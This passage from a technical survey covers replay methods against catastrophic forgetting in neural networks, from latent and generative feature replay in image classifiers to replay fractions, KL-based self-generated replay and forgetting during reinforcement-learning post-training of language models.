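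Fang and colleagues also tested what a model forgets under sequential training. They measured separately how well it chose actions from real images and how well it predicted images from real actions. After one further task, it kept only 8% of its ability to choose the right actions but 78% of its ability to predict images. A model can therefore produce a convincing video of a task it can no longer perform, so anyone who uses these rollouts for replay should check the actions rather than trust the images.

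## Replaying internal representations

Representation replay replays the activations that old images produce partway through the network, instead of the images themselves. Activations from the upper layers are easier to generate than images, and replaying them saves computation because they skip the early layers.

### The procedure

Call the layers below the replay point G and the layers above it F, so that the whole network computes F(G(x)). Representation replay has five steps:

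1. Train or pretrain the network until G produces useful features.
2. Freeze G, or slow its learning down.
3. Keep the activations z = G(x) of some old examples, or a generator that produces similar ones.
4. Run the new inputs through G and join their activations to the old ones at the replay layer.
5. Train F on the combined batch.

With weights a and b on the two parts, the loss is:

L_total = a × loss(F(G(x_new)), y_new) + b × loss(F(z_old), y_old)

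The old activations never pass through G, so the second term trains only F. In *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning*, Pellegrini, Graffieti and colleagues (2019) used batches of 21 new images and 107 stored activations, so only the 21 images had to pass through the lower layers.

If G is completely frozen, replaying z has the same effect as replaying x, apart from data augmentation. A stored activation comes from one version of an image, so the original cannot be cropped or flipped later.

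The lower layers are the natural ones to freeze because they change least. In *Generative Feature Replay For Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on four CIFAR-100 tasks in sequence with no protection against forgetting, and compared each layer's features with those it had produced when the task was new. The early layers' features stayed fairly similar, but the similarity fell steadily with depth, presumably because higher layers are more specific to a task.

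### Brain-inspired replay

The 2020 study in which van de Ven and colleagues found that generative replay failed on photographs also proposed a remedy, brain-inspired replay. It makes five changes to the standard method:

- The generator and the classifier become one network. This is a variational autoencoder with a classification layer on top of its encoder, the half that compresses the input. The decoder, the other half, generates the replay.
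- Each class gets its own region of the compressed space, a Gaussian with a trainable mean and spread. An ordinary autoencoder uses one Gaussian for everything, so it cannot produce a chosen class on request.
- Each class (or each task, on Permuted MNIST) switches off its own random subset of the decoder's hidden units. The network knows which class it is generating, so it can do this without a task label at test time. Classification uses only the encoder, which has no such switches.
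- The decoder stops at a hidden layer instead of continuing to pixels. On CIFAR-100, it generates the activations that the frozen convolutional layers would have produced.
- Generated examples carry soft targets for distillation, because a hard label could be harmful for a poor sample that lies between two classes.

To replay a maple tree, for example, the network draws a point from the maple region, applies the maple switches, and decodes the point into hidden activations. The rest works as in standard generative replay.

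Van de Ven and colleagues tested each of their changes by adding it alone to standard generative replay and by removing it from the full method. Replay at the hidden layer had the largest effect on class-incremental CIFAR-100. It also accounted for much of the improvement in the generated samples, which became more accurate and more varied. The other methods in the comparison used the same pretrained convolutional layers, so pretraining alone does not explain the gain.

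No single change was enough, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Class-specific generation and the switches helped mainly in combination with other changes. Merging the two networks was the only change the full method could do without, since its main purpose is to avoid needing a separate generator. In the task-incremental version of CIFAR-100, no individual change was necessary.

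Brain-inspired replay's best class-incremental result on CIFAR-100 was 34.4%, and it required adding synaptic intelligence, the parameter regulariser. In the 2022 comparison, joint training of a similar network reached 49.8%, and experience replay with 100 images per class reached 37.6%. Brain-inspired replay made generative replay workable on photographs, where it had barely worked before, but did not outperform a modest buffer of stored images.

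The same combination scored 90.4% on 100 Permuted MNIST tasks, where synaptic intelligence alone scored about 82%. The network in this test had no convolutional layers and used no hidden-layer replay, so the other changes also help with long sequences.

In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using either stored or generated examples. After each task, they fed the network noise that reflected only the average brightness of each input pixel. A local rule strengthened connections between neurons that fired in succession and weakened those where only the second neuron fired. The table gives class-incremental accuracy.

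| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| Sleep phase | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Replay of 0.75% of the old data | 79.9% | 39.4% |
| Both | 86.5% | 58.2% |

The sleep phase recovers a surprising amount from the weights alone, but it seems more useful alongside a small buffer than in place of one.

### Storing activations

Storing activations avoids the need for a generator, so the main decision is which layer to store. Pellegrini and colleagues tested this on a hard version of CORe50 with 50 classes and 391 training batches, nearly all of them short videos of a single object. They used MobileNetV1, a small image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and a buffer of 1,500 examples. The table shows the computation needed to run one replayed example forward, relative to starting from the image.

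| Replay point | Computation | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 100% | 77.3% |
| Fifth block, layer 1 | 59% | 72.8% |
| Fifth block, layer 4 | 32% | 72.2% |
| Fifth block, layer 5 | 23% | 68.6% |
| Fifth block, layer 6 | 14% | 65.2% |
| Last hidden layer | 0.03% | 59.8% |

Joint training reached about 85%, and similar methods without replay reached about 56%. Layer 4 of the fifth block is a sensible compromise, since replaying from any lower hidden layer adds at most one point. Replaying from the last hidden layer adds almost no overhead but gains only about four points.

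SLDA, the template classifier, scored 48.0% here, although in an earlier comparison on CORe50 it came within about a point of joint training. In that comparison, joint training used the same frozen features as SLDA. Here, joint training updated the whole network, and the 50 classes were also more finely divided than CORe50's usual ten. A template classifier can look nearly optimal when it is compared with joint training limited to the same features.

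Pellegrini and colleagues' method, latent replay, also did well in a domain-incremental setting. In a 2019 robot-vision contest, the classes stayed the same while new recordings arrived in 12 batches. Latent replay came second of seven finalists, with 97.7% accuracy and 1,500 stored examples. The winner scored 99.6% and stored 28,500 examples.

REMIND (replay using memory indexing) stores far more examples by compressing them. In *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Hayes, Kafle and colleagues (2019) trained an 18-layer network on the first 100 classes of ImageNet, froze all but its last three layers, then showed it the remaining images one at a time, once each. With each new image, those three layers also trained on 50 reconstructed old ones.

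REMIND compresses features with product quantisation, which cuts the activation vector at each position in the feature map into 32 pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest of 256 learned patterns. The buffer stores only the patterns' index numbers. REMIND kept 959,665 compressed examples in the memory that 10,000 images would take.

The scores below are the network's accuracy divided by that of a fully trained offline model, averaged over the sequence. On CORe50, the lower layers started from ImageNet weights.

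| Method | ImageNet | CORe50, new classes |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 0.306 | 0.690 |
| BiC | 0.440 | 0.410 |
| LUCIR | 0.614 | 0.510 |
| SLDA | 0.752 | 0.958 |
| REMIND | 0.855 | 0.978 |
| Offline training of the top layers only | 0.929 | 0.984 |

The first three methods were designed for many passes through large batches, so a single pass puts them at a disadvantage. Compression lowered REMIND's ImageNet score only slightly, from the 0.868 it reached with uncompressed features. Augmentation had a larger effect. Since the images were gone, Hayes and colleagues cropped the feature maps and blended pairs of them, and without this augmentation the score fell to 0.818.

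*Class Incremental Online Streaming Learning* (2021) objects that REMIND stores about a million examples where iCaRL stores 10,000, and that any method could use the same compression. The two buffers took up equal memory, though, and halving REMIND's buffer hardly changed its score. Even so, the full buffer held three quarters of ImageNet's training set. REMIND's result therefore demonstrates near-complete replay for the top layers, and is weak evidence about what a network can retain from a few examples per class.

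### Generating features

If no past data can be stored, even as activations, a generator can produce the activations to replay. This works better at higher layers. Liu and colleagues compared replay at different layers on four CIFAR-100 tasks. Final accuracy was 9.7% with generated images, about 20% with features from the first or second of the network's four blocks, and 41.5% with features from the last. Lower-level features are harder to generate, and replaying them leaves more layers above the replay point that can become biased towards the newest task.

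The generator can be very simple. Liu and colleagues compared a Gaussian for each class with a GAN, in experiments where the first task contained half the classes. On 100 ImageNet classes, the Gaussians roughly matched iCaRL with 20 stored images per class, and the GAN beat LUCIR, which also stored 20 images per class. On CIFAR-100, the GAN matched LUCIR over 5 or 10 further tasks and was slightly worse over 25.

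Diffusion models are even better at generating features for replay. In *Diffusion Model Meets Non-Exemplar Class-Incremental Learning and Beyond*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) froze the feature extractor after the first stage and trained a small diffusion model on its output. They rescaled each class's features to mean 0 and variance 1 before training, and reversed this after sampling. The model then has to learn only the shape of each cluster, because the stored means and variances give its position and size.

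The table compares three generators in this method on CIFAR-100, with accuracy averaged over all stages.

| Generator | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 67.8 | 67.1 | 63.2 |
| Variational autoencoder | 68.1 | 67.5 | 63.2 |
| Diffusion | 72.2 | 71.9 | 70.7 |

Diffusion loses only 1.5 points between 5 and 20 stages, probably partly because Zhang and colleagues train a separate generator on real features at each stage. This avoids the repeated copying that degrades generated images, but the collection of generators grows with the sequence.

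Features also take far less computation to generate than images. Twenty denoising steps were enough, and a single-step model still averaged 70.8% accuracy over 5 stages with stronger augmentation, compared with 72.8% for the full version. On CIFAR-100, feature replay reached a final accuracy of 61.0% with 10 million parameters, while replaying images from Stable Diffusion reached 50.9% with 860 million.

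Part of the gain comes from the extractor rather than the generator. Training the extractor with rotated images, stronger augmentation and a self-supervised loss added another four to five points. A much simpler method, which replays nothing and computes the loss over the new classes only, averaged between 55% and 59%. That is at least nine points below diffusion replay, but it is the baseline for judging whether a feature generator is worth using.

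### Frozen layers or stale activations

Freezing G keeps old activations valid, but the network can then only recombine features it already has. In the REMIND experiments, training only the top layers offline reached 0.929 of full performance on ImageNet, where the lower layers had learned from just 100 classes, and 0.984 on CORe50, where they had learned from all of ImageNet. The loss depends on how well the early training covers what comes later. Van de Ven and colleagues warn that rigid pretrained layers probably limit learning from images without natural statistics, and that other kinds of input would need different early layers.

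One option is to freeze fewer layers. *ACAE-REMIND for Online Continual Learning with Compressed Feature Replay* (2021) moves REMIND's replay point to an earlier, intermediate block, so more of the network can keep learning. REMIND's own compression did not work well at that depth.

If G keeps changing, stored activations go out of date, just as stored class means do, and F trains on activations that G no longer produces. Pellegrini and colleagues call this the aging effect, and found that freezing G's weights does not fully prevent it. Their network's normalisation layers rescale activations using running averages of recent inputs. These averages kept changing after the weights were frozen, so the activations changed too. Freezing the averages as well lowered final accuracy.

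To isolate the cause of the damage, they replayed the original images instead of stored activations, but still blocked weight changes below layer 4 of the fifth block. Accuracy rose almost to the level of ordinary image replay, so stale activations rather than frozen weights caused nearly all of the five-point loss at that layer.

### Detecting and correcting drift

Accuracy on the stored activations can hide drift, because F continues to train on them. A more reliable check requires a few old inputs along with their stored activations. After each task, run the inputs through the current G and measure:

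drift(x) = ‖G_now(x) − z_stored‖ / ‖z_stored‖

If F's accuracy stays high on the stored activations but falls on the fresh ones, the buffer is out of date.

Liu and colleagues measured drift with canonical correlation analysis, which finds similarities between two sets of features even if they are not aligned. The method helps show whether information has survived, but it is less suitable for checking a buffer, because rotated features can score as highly similar and still be useless to an F trained on the old arrangement.

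Several corrections exist:

- Slow the drift. Pellegrini and colleagues made the running averages adapt more slowly for latent replay than for image replay. They also relied on fresh examples to renew the buffer, which does not help classes that never return.
- Penalise changes to G's output. Liu and colleagues used distillation to keep its features for the new images close to those from the previous version. With the same feature generator, this ended at 42.2% on four CIFAR-100 tasks, compared with 21.2% for EWC. Protecting important weights evidently does not keep the features in place. But distillation on new images can still let the features of very different old images drift.
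- Store inputs and activations together. Balaji (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Memory Replay in Large Scale Continual Learning*, found that intermediate features drift even under ordinary experience replay when the buffer is small. The remedy was to save a compressed copy of the activations with each input, and to train the network to reproduce them when it replays the input. This adds little memory but requires keeping the inputs.
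- Generate images, but judge them by their features. Thandiackal, Portenier and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Feature-driven Image Replay for Continual Learning*, trained a generator whose images must produce the same hidden features as real ones. The images pass through the whole classifier, so every layer can keep learning and image augmentation is available again. The generator does have to produce pixels, however, which is the difficulty that feature replay was meant to avoid.

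### Large pretrained encoders

Freezing has much smaller drawbacks when the encoder is large and pretrained. *LibContinual* (2025) describes a fully frozen encoder as the most direct and robust way to keep features stable, and cautious fine-tuning as the alternative when new tasks need more flexibility. It suggests that for many problems the difficulty lies in using the encoder's existing features rather than learning new ones.

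Some encoders can't be changed, because a company hosts them and returns only their output. In *Black-Box Continual Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed a method for this case. For each class, they fit a mixture of four Gaussians to CLIP's image features, then sample artificial features from it during later tasks. They train nothing except one vector per class, which starts from CLIP's encoding of the class name.

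After training on ten datasets in sequence, the model reached 85.4% accuracy when choosing among all classes, compared with 61.0% for CLIP without further training. The 85.4% includes the effect of a small adjustment to the class vectors, made using test images the model classified with confidence. Adding replay raised final accuracy by 6.9 points. The encoder could not drift, so replay must have helped by training old and new classes against each other.

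The usefulness of frozen features varied by dataset. On satellite images, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 95.9%, so CLIP's features contained the information needed to tell the classes apart, even though its own classification was poor. On aircraft models, accuracy reached only 53.2%. Replacing CLIP with a larger version of SigLIP 2, a newer encoder, raised this to 79.6% with the same replay method. When accuracy is low on one unfamiliar domain, a better encoder may therefore help more than better replay.

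*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) applies the approach beyond classification, to image generators.

### Devices with little memory

Latent replay was meant for small devices from the start. Pellegrini and colleagues built an Android app that records a 20-second video of an object and learns from 100 of its frames in under a second after recording ends. The app replays 500 stored examples at the last hidden layer. It runs the new frames through the frozen layers during recording, so only the final layer is left to train.

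Newer work compresses the buffer further. *Memory Efficient Continual Learning for Edge-Based Visual Anomaly Detection* (2025) stores feature maps as 8-bit integers, along with the minimum and scale needed to restore approximate values, and tests product quantisation. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) applies compressed replay to object detection, where the network must locate objects as well as name them. It cuts replay memory more than sixtyfold compared with raw images, so a useful buffer fits in the 64 kilobytes typical of a microcontroller.

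Training is now the harder part, because backpropagation has to hold the activations and gradients of every trainable layer in memory. *Latent Replay Detection* leaves training entirely on a microcontroller as an open problem. *Hypnos* (November 2026), a paper on learning hardware, credits an earlier platform with the first on-device solution of CORe50, using a quantised buffer of activations, but concludes that running backpropagation alongside a full replay buffer exceeds the usual microcontroller budget. The platforms it reviews that handle real images all update their long-term memory offline in batches, while fully on-chip learning from a live stream has worked only on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Where backpropagation does not fit, class means on frozen features are the obvious fallback, because updating them takes only a forward pass.

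## Replay when training language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), first from a huge general corpus in pretraining and then from smaller, more specialised data. Developers may continue pretraining on a new domain or language, finetune on examples of a task, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Each of these stages can erase earlier abilities. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on a billion tokens of legal text. It then scored 22.5% on the non-law subjects of MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, which is no better than guessing. With replay of text generated by the original model, it scored about 40%.

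### What differs from image classification

The boundaries between tasks are vague in language-model training. A general web corpus already contains some law, German and code, so a domain added later is rarely entirely new. Most language-model training is domain-incremental, because the model receives no task label and always predicts tokens from the same vocabulary.

A class-incremental problem can still arise in a language model's vocabulary. Each training step raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of the others, so a token that never occurs in the new data only has its score lowered. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trace much of the forgetting to the output weights of these missing tokens. Their one-line change to the optimiser removed 39% to 68% of forgetting in seven stable configurations, on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters.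 It needs no old data and works well with replay. Together they removed 80% of forgetting in a test with a Qwen model and Korean text.

Forgetting in language models affects broad abilities rather than a list of classes. A model trained on legal text may get worse at arithmetic, conversation or following instructions. Researchers usually measure this as a rise in loss on general text or a drop in benchmark scores. *CapTrack* (2026) compared legal post-training with and without general replay data. Replay reduced forgetting for some abilities and increased it for others, particularly those concerning behaviour and adherence to protocols.

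Most open-weight models are released without their pretraining data. A team can instead replay a public corpus that resembles the original, or text generated by the model itself, since a language model learns to produce text like its training data.

### Why a weight penalty is not enough

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer replay to parameter regularisation. They analyse a one-layer transformer that learns facts as associations between tokens and answers. In this model, the associations settle at the frequencies in the current training data, wherever they started. If new data make up a share α of the mixture, the end point for a token is:

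association = (1 − α) × old frequencies + α × new frequencies

Without replay, α is 1 and the old term vanishes. A penalty such as EWC slows movement towards this end point. According to their analysis, the penalty could preserve what the model knows about a token only if every weight attached to that token were important, which they consider unrealistic.

In one test, Pythia-160M, a small language model, learned made-up biographies of 120,000 people, five-sixths of them in pretraining and the rest afterwards. Elastic weight consolidation slowed the forgetting of the first group but left the final result unchanged. Replay preserved a substantial amount of the old knowledge even at 10% of the data. Replaying one biography of each person worked better than replaying two biographies of half the people, although the amount of text was similar.

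The theory does not rule out all penalties. In its equations, changing the strength of the penalty can trade old knowledge against new, and a very strong penalty would stop the weights from moving at all. But the experiment fits EWC's poor record in class-incremental learning, and the comparison of biographies suggests that replay should cover many different facts.

### How much old data to mix in

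Published replay fractions differ widely. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) continued pretraining Llama 3 8B, drawing each batch from a general corpus with 10% probability. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used 50% replay, or about 300 million of 600 million tokens.

The most systematic study suggests that much less can be enough for finetuning on small datasets. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters. They finetuned each on 12 domains, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new text and replacing 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the training mixture with pretraining data. They stopped each run where the loss on held-out text from the new domain was lowest. The 1,500 runs fit this formula:

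L_after = L_before + A × D^β / [(1 + B p) N]^α + E

L_before and L_after are the losses on general text before and after finetuning. D is the number of unique new tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the replay fraction. The positive constants A, B, E, α and β vary by domain. Forgetting increases with D, because the model trains for longer before it overfits, and decreases as N or p increases. A replay fraction of p has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + Bp times larger.

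The table shows the factor, calculated from the fitted constants, by which replay shrinks the middle term of the formula. A value of 4 means the term is a quarter as large with replay as without it.

| Replay fraction | Wikipedia | Scientific papers | Mathematics exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 28.5 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 11.8 | 93.1 |

Bethune and colleagues recommend 1% replay as a rule of thumb. Replay helps most on domains unlike the pretraining data, such as the mathematics exercises, which also cause the most forgetting. E, the part of the forgetting that replay does not reduce, is about 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain. It arises because finetuning uses a higher learning rate than the end of pretraining did, which undoes some of the benefit of pretraining's final, low-rate steps.

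With 1% replay, one typical run needed only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining data, so a small store can be enough, but not for long runs. When finetuning data were plentiful and pretraining data scarce, the smallest model was trained on the same replayed text many times, overfitted to it and forgot more.

The 1% rule may also be too low for continued pretraining. In a test on legal text, described below, a 12-billion-parameter model with 10% replay still ended with its general loss 0.125 higher than before. A sensible starting point is 1% replay for a short finetuning run and about 10% for continued pretraining, adjusted after measuring the general loss.

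### Replay can also help with the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can improve performance on the new task, even though every step on old data is a step not spent on that task. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models on general web text, then finetuned them on 4 million tokens of a target domain. When they added replay steps, they removed the same number from pretraining, so every run used 4 billion tokens in total.

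They report the result as a gain in data efficiency, where a gain of 2 means training without replay would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss. The best replay fraction gave gains of 1.87 on Flan (instruction following), 1.49 on FineMath (mathematics) and 1.09 on StarCoder (code).

The likely reason is overfitting. With only 4 million target tokens, the model has to train on them repeatedly, and general text between the repeats makes them harder to memorise. Bethune and colleagues saw a similar effect on some domains, where a little pretraining data lowered the loss on new text but too much raised it again. Wang and colleagues' legal experiment is consistent with this, since replay also raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU's law questions from 24.4% to 30.9%.

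Kotha and Liang then tried replay on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, without access to the original training data. Replaying public instruction-following data improved a web-browsing agent's accuracy by up to 4.5%. For a model trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, replaying a public web corpus improved accuracy on Basque questions by about 2%. If the amount of target data stays fixed, a replay fraction ρ multiplies the number of training steps by 1/(1 − ρ), so 20% replay needs 25% more steps.

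However, replay does not substitute for early exposure to the domain. In a second set of experiments, Kotha and Liang used one continuous learning-rate schedule and allowed some target data into pretraining. The table gives data-efficiency gains over the same schedule with no replay and all the target data at the end.

| Target domain | Replay only | Best mix of replay and early target data |
|---|---|---|
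| Flan | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| FineMath | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Early exposure more than doubled the gain on Flan but did not increase it on StarCoder. When three-quarters of the StarCoder data appeared in the first stage, replay no longer helped. The continuous schedule helped more than replay, improving data efficiency by a factor of 2.8 to 9.9 over ordinary finetuning. A team that controls pretraining should therefore include some domain data from the start. Replay is one of the few improvements still available to teams that download a finished model.

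### Letting the model's losses set the amount

A fixed fraction spends as much on old text that the model still remembers as on text it is losing. *Replay on Demand*, a method from September 2026, adjusts both the amount and the choice of replayed text during training. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, give every candidate example a score:

- For a new example, the score is the current model's loss minus the loss of a specialist, a copy of the model already trained on the new domain. It estimates how much the model still has to learn.
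- For an old example, the score is the current model's loss minus the original model's loss. It measures how much the model has forgotten.

At each step, the method scores twice as many examples as the batch can hold, half of them new and half old, and trains on the highest-scoring half. At the start, the current model is the original model, so every old example scores zero and training uses mostly new data. As the model learns the new domain and forgets old material, old examples make up more of the batch. Their share reached 19% to 32% by the end, depending on the model and domain.

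With this method, a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model learned legal text as well as it did with 10% fixed replay, while its general loss rose by 0.071 rather than 0.125. When the same model learned German, the method replayed the categories of old data that the model was most prone to forget at up to 2.1 times their share of the pool.

The next table gives results for three target models. The last column is the average drop, in percentage points, over four groups of abilities. For the two larger models, a smaller model chose the batches.

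| Target model and method | Loss on new domain | Rise in general loss | Drop on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no replay | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32% replay | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Replay on Demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |
| Nemotron-30B, no replay | 1.812 | 0.437 | 5.0 |
| Nemotron-30B, 32% replay | 1.818 | 0.130 | 2.3 |
| Nemotron-30B, Replay on Demand | 1.805 | 0.076 | 2.7 |
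| Qwen3.5-35B, no replay | 1.777 | 0.483 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, 32% replay | 1.753 | 0.027 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Replay on Demand | 1.751 | 0.024 | 5.0 |

In all three cases, Replay on Demand learned the new domain slightly better than 32% fixed replay but preserved benchmark scores less well. The gap in benchmark scores was largest for Qwen3.5-9B, mainly in reasoning and mathematics. Qwen's pretraining data are not public, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's instead, and they suggest that the loss on this substitute was a noisier measure of what Qwen was forgetting.

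The method's main benefit is avoiding a search over replay fractions. It needs a specialist model and a forward pass over two candidates for every example it trains on. A forward pass is usually estimated to take a third of the computation of a full training step, so the scoring adds about two-thirds to the computation. Letting a smaller model choose the batches avoids most of that extra computation.

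*When to Review* (2026) adapts a related idea from flashcard software. Its method schedules reviews separately for each example, so that those the model is likely to forget return sooner than those it has retained.

### Self-generated text and the KL objective

Marek and colleagues studied what to do when the old data are missing, and also which loss to use on the replayed text. They added a weighted replay loss to the loss on the new data, as in experience replay, and compared two versions of it. One is ordinary next-token prediction, which treats each token of the replayed text as the right answer. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position in the text, with p_old for the original model, p_θ for the model in training and v for the possible next tokens:

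KL = Σ_v p_old(v) log [p_old(v) / p_θ(v)]

This is distillation from the original model, apart from a constant that does not affect training. It penalises any change in the model's predictions on the replayed text.

The original model generated the replay data by sampling each token from its predicted probabilities until the text reached a fixed length. The researchers' own pretrained models started from a marker that identified the corpus. The method is harder to apply to a chat model, which learned to answer questions rather than to write them. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the special token that marks the beginning of a text, and it produced text resembling its pretraining data, including the opening of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

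They tested the approach at three sizes:

- A 2-million-parameter model learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in sequence. Ordinary training destroyed each old skill. With self-generated replay, the model forgot nothing, and four tasks were too few to show the compounding errors that trouble image generators.
- A 205-million-parameter model, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, learned from 10 million tokens of mathematics. KL replay nearly eliminated forgetting, and self-generated text worked as well as the real pretraining data. Next-token replay was only slightly worse.
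- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. KL replay preserved almost all of its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge.

The second experiment also tested LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. LoRA led to less learning and more forgetting than standard finetuning, so training fewer weights is not a reliable defence against forgetting.

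### Why next-token replay can backfire

The Llama experiment also tested text from the training data of OLMo 3, an open model, as a substitute for Llama's unpublished data. KL replay worked as well on this text as on Llama's own, but next-token replay on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than finetuning with no replay.

The two losses have different targets. Suppose that, at some point in an OLMo text, the original Llama gives "river" a probability of 60% and "lake" 40%, and the text continues with "lake". Next-token training pushes "lake" towards 100%. KL training keeps the probabilities at 60% and 40%. In terms of the scores that the model converts into probabilities, the gradients at each position are:

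next-token gradient = p_θ − (1 for the actual token, 0 for all others)

KL gradient = p_θ − p_old

At the start of finetuning, p_θ equals p_old, so the KL gradient is zero on any text and grows only as the model drifts. The next-token gradient is already large on individual samples. On text sampled from the original model, it averages to zero because words appear at the rates the model predicts, such as "lake" in 40% of samples and "river" in 60%. On OLMo text the frequencies differ, so the gradient pushes the model towards OLMo's distribution. Replay then becomes a second new task, as Marek and colleagues suggest.

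The two losses therefore have the same expected gradient on self-generated text, but the next-token loss is noisier because it uses only one sampled token at each position. On text from other sources, KL is clearly the safer choice. Computing KL requires the original model's probabilities for the replayed tokens, so either its weights or its stored outputs must be available.

Replaying substitute text with the next-token loss does not always do harm. Kotha and Liang used public substitutes successfully with Llama, though they measured performance on the new task rather than forgetting. Thede and colleagues greatly reduced Qwen's forgetting by replaying Nemotron data with the standard next-token loss. The result probably depends on how different the substitute is from the original data and how heavily it is weighted in the loss.

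Replay also allows faster training. In Marek and colleagues' experiments with 6-million-parameter models, a low learning rate reduced forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed. With replay, they could use a high rate and reach the same loss on the new data much sooner without much forgetting.

### What free sampling may miss

A model that generates text freely produces common kinds of text often and obscure facts rarely. Near-perfect scores on broad benchmarks therefore do not show that it has kept every fact. Wang and colleagues' biographies are a stricter test because the model must recall attributes of 100,000 people.

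They compared three ways of prompting the original model for replay text. LAMOL, an older method, uses special tokens as prompts. A second method uses random snippets of the new training data. Their own method, STOC (selecting tokens via attention contribution), uses the snippets to which the model pays most attention, on the theory that these tokens carry the most specific knowledge. The table shows how often Pythia-160M got the first token of an old fact right immediately after learning the new ones. A comparable model scored about 95% straight after pretraining.

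| Prompts for replay text | Half replay | 10% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Random snippets | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| LAMOL | 21.0% | 12.9% |
| STOC | 55.9% | 22.0% |
| STOC, with the first six layers frozen | 59.1% | 44.8% |

STOC works much better than the other two, but the model still lost over a third of its old facts when half the training data were replay. These tests used next-token training on a small model, so the KL loss or a larger model might give better results. If a model must retain specific facts, such as product codes or drug doses, the replay set should include real text about them where possible. Generated text can also reproduce personal data that the model memorised, so it is not necessarily safer to store than real text.

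### The capacity limit

No replay method can preserve everything in a model with no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues' 6-million-parameter model from the first section, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, had none left, and a KL penalty didn't help at any strength. Earlier estimates put the capacity of transformers at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model of this size.

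Two further experiments separated the effects of model size and length of pretraining. In the first, all the models had 6 million parameters, and those with longer pretraining forgot more. In the second, models of different sizes trained until they reached the same loss on English, and the larger ones forgot less. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a great deal of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data.

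If a stronger replay term only slows learning on the new task, and a weaker one only brings the forgetting back, the model may not have enough capacity for both the old and new tasks. In that case, a larger model might help, but more replay will not. A poor learning rate can produce similar symptoms, so it is worth ruling out first.

Some commercial models train on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run. These models may still have spare capacity, since the number of tokens per parameter at which a model reaches its limit may depend on its size and data. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct still had enough capacity to learn Verilog with almost no forgetting.

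### From small models to large ones

Most of Marek and colleagues' experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and only the Verilog test reached a billion. Almost all the experiments involved a single new task. They are good evidence about mechanisms, such as the difference between the two losses, but weaker evidence about how much replay a large model needs.

Scaling laws are supposed to bridge this gap. Bethune and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to 334 million parameters, finetuned on up to 3 million new tokens, then predicted the general loss of models two to four times larger on up to 30 million tokens. The average error was 0.83% of the whole loss, most of which was there before finetuning. If the loss is 3, that error is 0.025, which may be a sizeable part of the forgetting in a large model.

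The formula also predicts that larger models forget less, other things being equal. But in Thede and colleagues' results, general loss without replay rose by 0.483 for Qwen3.5-35B, compared with 0.419 for the 9-billion-parameter version. Scale alone evidently does not protect a model during continued pretraining. Replay worked at both sizes, and batches chosen by a 4-billion-parameter model worked for one almost nine times larger. The direction of the small-model results therefore seems to hold for larger models, but the right replay fraction still needs to be tested on the target model or a closely related one.

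### Replay during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model can forget even when the set of training questions never changes. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) explains this using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm. The model writes several answers to each question, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's training signal is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every signal is zero.

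Once the model has mastered a question, that question no longer provides a training signal, and updates on other questions can gradually damage the skill. The signal returns if the model starts making occasional mistakes, so it can relearn. But if the model forgets so thoroughly that it never samples a correct answer, the signal stays at zero and it cannot recover.

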